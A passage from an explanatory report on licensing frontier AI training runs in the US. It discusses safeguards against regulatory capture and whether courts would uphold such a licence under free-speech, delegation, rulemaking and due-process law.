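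Overall, the record does not support the claim that large AI companies have campaigned steadily for licences to keep out newcomers. OpenAI called for licences when Congress had no bill to pass, then resisted or tried to soften rules that were weaker than licensing but might have taken effect. This fits the fear, expressed by most of Wei's interviewees, that companies would use their influence to avoid regulation. It also fits the more innocent explanation that executives changed their minds about the danger or about the government's competence. In either case, supporters of training licences should worry more that companies will weaken the law, before or after it passes, than that they will design it to keep out competitors.

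### Safeguards against capture

Conflict-of-interest rules, such as those in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, are the most common safeguard. They make it harder to trade favours, but they also exclude many people who understand current models. Higher pay and better-trained ethics offices would help. One of Wei's interviewees said conflict reviews for AI jobs are less rigorous than those in older fields, partly because the reviewers do not know the industry.

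Licence fees could pay for staff, so the agency wouldn't have to rely on Congress for that money every year. In 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of the $4.6 billion that the FDA spent on the safety of medical products. But the FDA collects fees from a large industry, whereas an agency licensing frontier AI might collect most of its fees from about five companies. If each paid an equal share, losing one would cost the agency a fifth of its fee income, so officials might hesitate to refuse one a licence. Congress could reduce this risk by fixing the fees in law and charging them whether or not an application succeeds. It could also use some of the money to subsidise newcomers.

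Deadlines protect applicants from endless delay, but their effect depends on what happens when officials miss one. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962 after a drug disaster. If a missed deadline means approval, companies have a reason to keep the licensor short of staff. If it means refusal, officials can block a training run by doing nothing, which would hurt newcomers most. Under a staged licence, a missed deadline could allow only the first stage of training, provided the company had passed its security inspection.

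Appeals mostly correct mistaken refusals. A company will appeal if it is refused a licence, and a rich one can afford to do so repeatedly, but usually nobody appeals against an approval that was too generous. Guha and colleagues note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets members of the public comment on reactor licences and take part in hearings. Ordinary hearings would not work as well for training runs, because much of the application would have to stay secret. Congress could instead appoint a public advocate, a safeguard that Wei and colleagues take from research on capture, and give that person access to the file and a right to appeal.

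Clear published standards would make any appeal more useful. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* warns that broad standards leave officials more discretion than precise rules do, and so more room for informal influence. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that rules-based financial audits in Belgium reduced errors and made auditors more independent. New York City's law requiring audits of hiring software lacked clear standards, and the city had to delay enforcement twice because so many people asked what the audits required.

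Independent auditors would give the licensor a second source of expertise, but their independence depends partly on who pays them. Under one definition from Guha and colleagues, an auditor is independent if its audit fee is its only income from the company. A stricter definition would forbid even the fee. They cite an experiment with pollution auditors in India, which found that auditors reported more truthfully when factories could no longer choose and pay them directly. Social ties can also influence auditors, and one of Wei's interviewees pointed out that AI auditors attend the same events as the people they audit.

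There are so few frontier developers that a private auditor would struggle to survive losing one as a client. In an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan suggests that, with about five companies to assess, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The government would still have to recruit those assessors. If it had to use private auditors at first, the licensor could choose the auditor for each application and pay from a common fund, so that a company could not dismiss its auditor over unfavorable findings.

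## Whether US courts would uphold a training licence

No American court has ruled on a training licence. A company that was denied one would probably argue that the scheme restricted its speech, that the agency lacked authority from Congress, or that officials had treated it unfairly. Published standards and a right of appeal, which help protect a licensor from capture, would also help the licence survive in court.

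Mark and Scher conclude that licensing AI would be lawful if Congress wrote the statute carefully. Their free-speech analysis is mostly about releasing models, so it would have to be adapted to cover a training licence. The summary page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), calls the paper a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

### Prior restraint

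A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. US courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A district court blocked a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A forecast that a model might be dangerous would rarely meet this test.

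Courts are less hostile to a licensing scheme that affects speech, provided it limits officials' discretion. Mark and Scher list four safeguards:

1. clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
2. a prompt decision;
3. access to a court;
4. a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework lacked at least the first two. Courts require less when a permit does not depend on what people say. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court required only adequate standards and effective court review.

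### Is starting a computation speech?

None of these rules applies unless training counts as speech, or restricts it. Three older appeals court cases concern computer code:

- In *Bernstein* (1999), a professor needed a government licence before he could publish encryption code. The Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form of a program that people can read, was expressive as cryptographers used it. The court later withdrew the opinion, so it binds nobody.
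- In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general. It left a lower court to decide whether the export rules were still justified.
- In *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the software did.

The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must be substantially related to an important government interest. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out particular content. That standard is much harder to satisfy, since the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

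All three cases were about publishing code. A training licence requirement would let a company publish its training program and write papers about it, but not run it on 20,000 chips without permission. *Corley* supports treating publishing and running code differently, since the court said that a programmer's commands to a computer are "never protected".

The most relevant recent ruling, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), supports the same conclusion. The Third Circuit considered a state law that bans giving unlicensed people files for 3D-printing guns. It held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. Judges must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files expressed,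 even after the trial court invited it to add details.

A training run looks functional on that test. The program sends chips instructions for adjusting a model's parameters, and it communicates nothing to anyone while it runs. Someone could learn from watching a run, but the Third Circuit held that a capacity to communicate is not enough, citing a scholar's example that robbing a bank may be the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

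The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but several leading AI developers are in California. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the ruling could help technology companies because it confirms that some code is speech. In August 2026 the gun-file company asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026), arguing that the appeals courts disagree.

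### The editorial argument

A developer's best reply is that training involves choices about expression. Barthold's *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data, sets alignment objectives and shapes guardrails. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies' choices about which posts to show can be protected editorial judgement. Paradis's *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) also draws on *Moody*. Özden's *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026) points to the document Anthropic uses to shape the character and values of its Claude models.

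Controlling only machines would not fully protect a licence from a First Amendment challenge. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. A government could burden expression in much the same way by restricting the chips used to produce a language model.

Salib points out in the Washington University Law Review that no human writes a model's parameters and that developers cannot specify or predict its outputs in much detail. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that outputs are not speech because models lack intentions. These points are stronger for pre-training than for post-training, when developers deliberately teach a model how to answer.

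The outcome may depend on what the licensor examines. If it asked about compute, security and whether the model could carry out cyberattacks, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat preventing AI disasters as an important interest, because they have already accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important interests. If the licensor required models to give particular political answers, strict scrutiny would be much more likely, and the licence would probably be struck down.

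A condition that barred training on papers about how to make pathogens would be harder to judge, because it singles out a subject. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let it ban people from teaching even peaceful skills to terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent fits biological weapons better than loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

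### Publishing weights and running a service

A licence to publish weights is easier to challenge than a licence to train, because publication sends something to other people. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights function mainly as instructions for machines. Mark and Scher agree and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They say that *Bernstein* denied protection to object code, but the Third Circuit notes that the *Bernstein* court expressed no opinion on it. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them might have a stronger First Amendment claim than a company supplying a product.

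A licence to offer a chatbot is the most open of the three licences to a First Amendment challenge, because users read the chatbot's text and use the chatbot to write their own. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* argues that many outputs easily meet the existing tests for protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use a model to produce, but not to give the model itself rights.

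Training licences could become more attractive to governments if courts strongly protected finished models. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz predicts that if courts stopped officials from controlling how people use a model, the government would try to prevent companies from training sufficiently advanced models.

### What Congress must authorise

Even if training is not speech, an agency needs legal authority to forbid it. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. Whether an agency can stop the largest AI companies from training models would almost certainly count as a major question.

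Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license training runs. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence. They think the Act might support a requirement to report large training runs, but would be a risky basis for restricting models.

Smith's article in Lawfare considers which agency would do the job well. Despite its subtitle, "Legal Considerations and Best Practices", it does not address these constitutional questions, including whether a president could create a licensor alone. Of the agencies Smith considers, the Commerce Department was already due to receive reports under the Defense Production Act, the Energy Department has its national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets, and a new agency could specialise. Mark and Scher would also accept either a new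 or an existing agency, but only after Congress had given it the power.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an older export control law to require a licence before foreign nationals could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", because users receive answers but never see the weights or source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible. No court settled the question, because a customer that had sued dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Export law would be an even weaker basis for a training licence, because training a model in an American data centre does not by itself export anything.

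### How much Congress can leave to the licensor

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Laws have usually met this test easily. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level needed to protect public health. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court kept the test and upheld a system under which a regulator sets the contributions that telecommunications companies pay towards universal service.

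Congress could probably start with a threshold of 10^26 operations and tell the licensing body to revise it to cover runs likely to produce specified dangerous abilities. An instruction to license "unsafe AI" would be riskier because it gives officials and judges little guidance.

Courts also no longer defer to an agency merely because its reading of an unclear statute is reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive if it is thorough and consistent. If Congress did not define "training run", for example, a judge would decide whether post-training counted. But under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If Congress told the licensor to define the term within stated limits, a court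 would check whether the licensor had stayed within them and given good reasons.

Congress has less freedom to protect the licensor from the president. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss the heads of regulatory commissions at will. Ben Rossen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concludes that the ruling would apply to the leaders of a commission that licensed major training runs. ControlAI's proposed commission could still have members from both parties, but a president could remove any who refused to favour an ally or block a critic.

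### The time it takes to write a rule

The licensor would also have to follow the usual rulemaking procedures. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a draft, 30 to 60 days or more for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. That can add up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, a new threshold would be more than three times too high by the end of the process.

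A separate law on government paperwork could delay the application form. Mark and Scher estimate that the process it requires takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268.

One proposal would have Congress exempt AI licensing from both public comment and White House review. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a court let aviation officials do so for security rules after the September 11 attacks. But another court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transport, partly because it found that officials had misused the exception.

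A complete exemption from public comment would let the agency act quickly, but outsiders would have fewer chances to catch mistakes or favouritism, and the agency might have a thinner record to defend in court. Congress could instead exempt only routine changes, such as lowering a threshold by a published formula, and require public comment on new grounds for refusal.

### What officials owe an applicant

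The Constitution's guarantee of due process generally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. A new applicant may not yet have a liberty or property interest to protect. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a lecturer whose one-year contract had ended had no right to a hearing, because he had only a hope of renewal. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognise a property interest in a model before it exists, but that a company could be more inclined to claim one if it has already spent money on preparation. They advise Congress to state when any entitlement begins and to make licences expire.

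Ordinary administrative law would still protect the applicant. Federal agencies must decide licence applications within a reasonable time and briefly explain any refusal, and courts can order an agency to act if it delays unreasonably. A company that has already reserved its chips would benefit more from a fixed deadline in the statute.

A company that already holds a licence has a stronger due process claim than an applicant. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be at fault. A licensor would normally need to hold a hearing before revoking a training licence too, but courts have allowed officials to act first in emergencies, for example to seize diseased food. A staged licence would reduce the need for such hearings, because the company would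 have little basis for claiming a right to train beyond the next test point.

The law must also give fair notice of what it forbids. The Third Circuit rejected a claim that New Jersey's law was too vague, explaining that a law may depend on a fact that is hard to prove, as long as it is clear what the fact is. A compute threshold easily meets that standard. A criminal ban on systems that match people across "a broad range" of tasks is more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, because a developer might not know which tasks count.

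### When the refusal rests on a forecast

A court can overturn an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for instance, officials ignored an important issue or gave reasons that contradict the evidence. A decision based on an uncertain forecast does not automatically fail this test. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright* did not change this, since it concerned the meaning of statutes.

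Suppose the licensor refused the hypothetical company's run because it made a larger allowance for better post-training than the company did, which pushed the forecast over the limit. A court would probably uphold the refusal if officials had explained their allowance and used it for every applicant. It would be more likely to overturn the refusal if they had ignored the company's tests on older models or used a smaller allowance for a rival. Mark and Scher also advise keeping records that justify any difference in treatment, in case a company claims that officials singled it out irrationally.

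The free-speech question could decide who wins when the evidence about a training run's risks is evenly balanced. Congress can generally put the burden of proof on the developer of a hazardous activity, as Belfield proposes, and the developer would then lose. But if courts treated training as protected speech and the licence as a restriction on its content, the fourth safeguard would put the burden on the government, and the developer would win on the same evidence.

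Under either ruling, a refusal based on facts officials can prove, such as an insecure data centre, would be easier to defend than one based on a forecast. Congress could put the rules for training, publishing weights and offering a service in separate parts of the statute, so that a court could strike down the rules for chatbots and leave the training licence in force.
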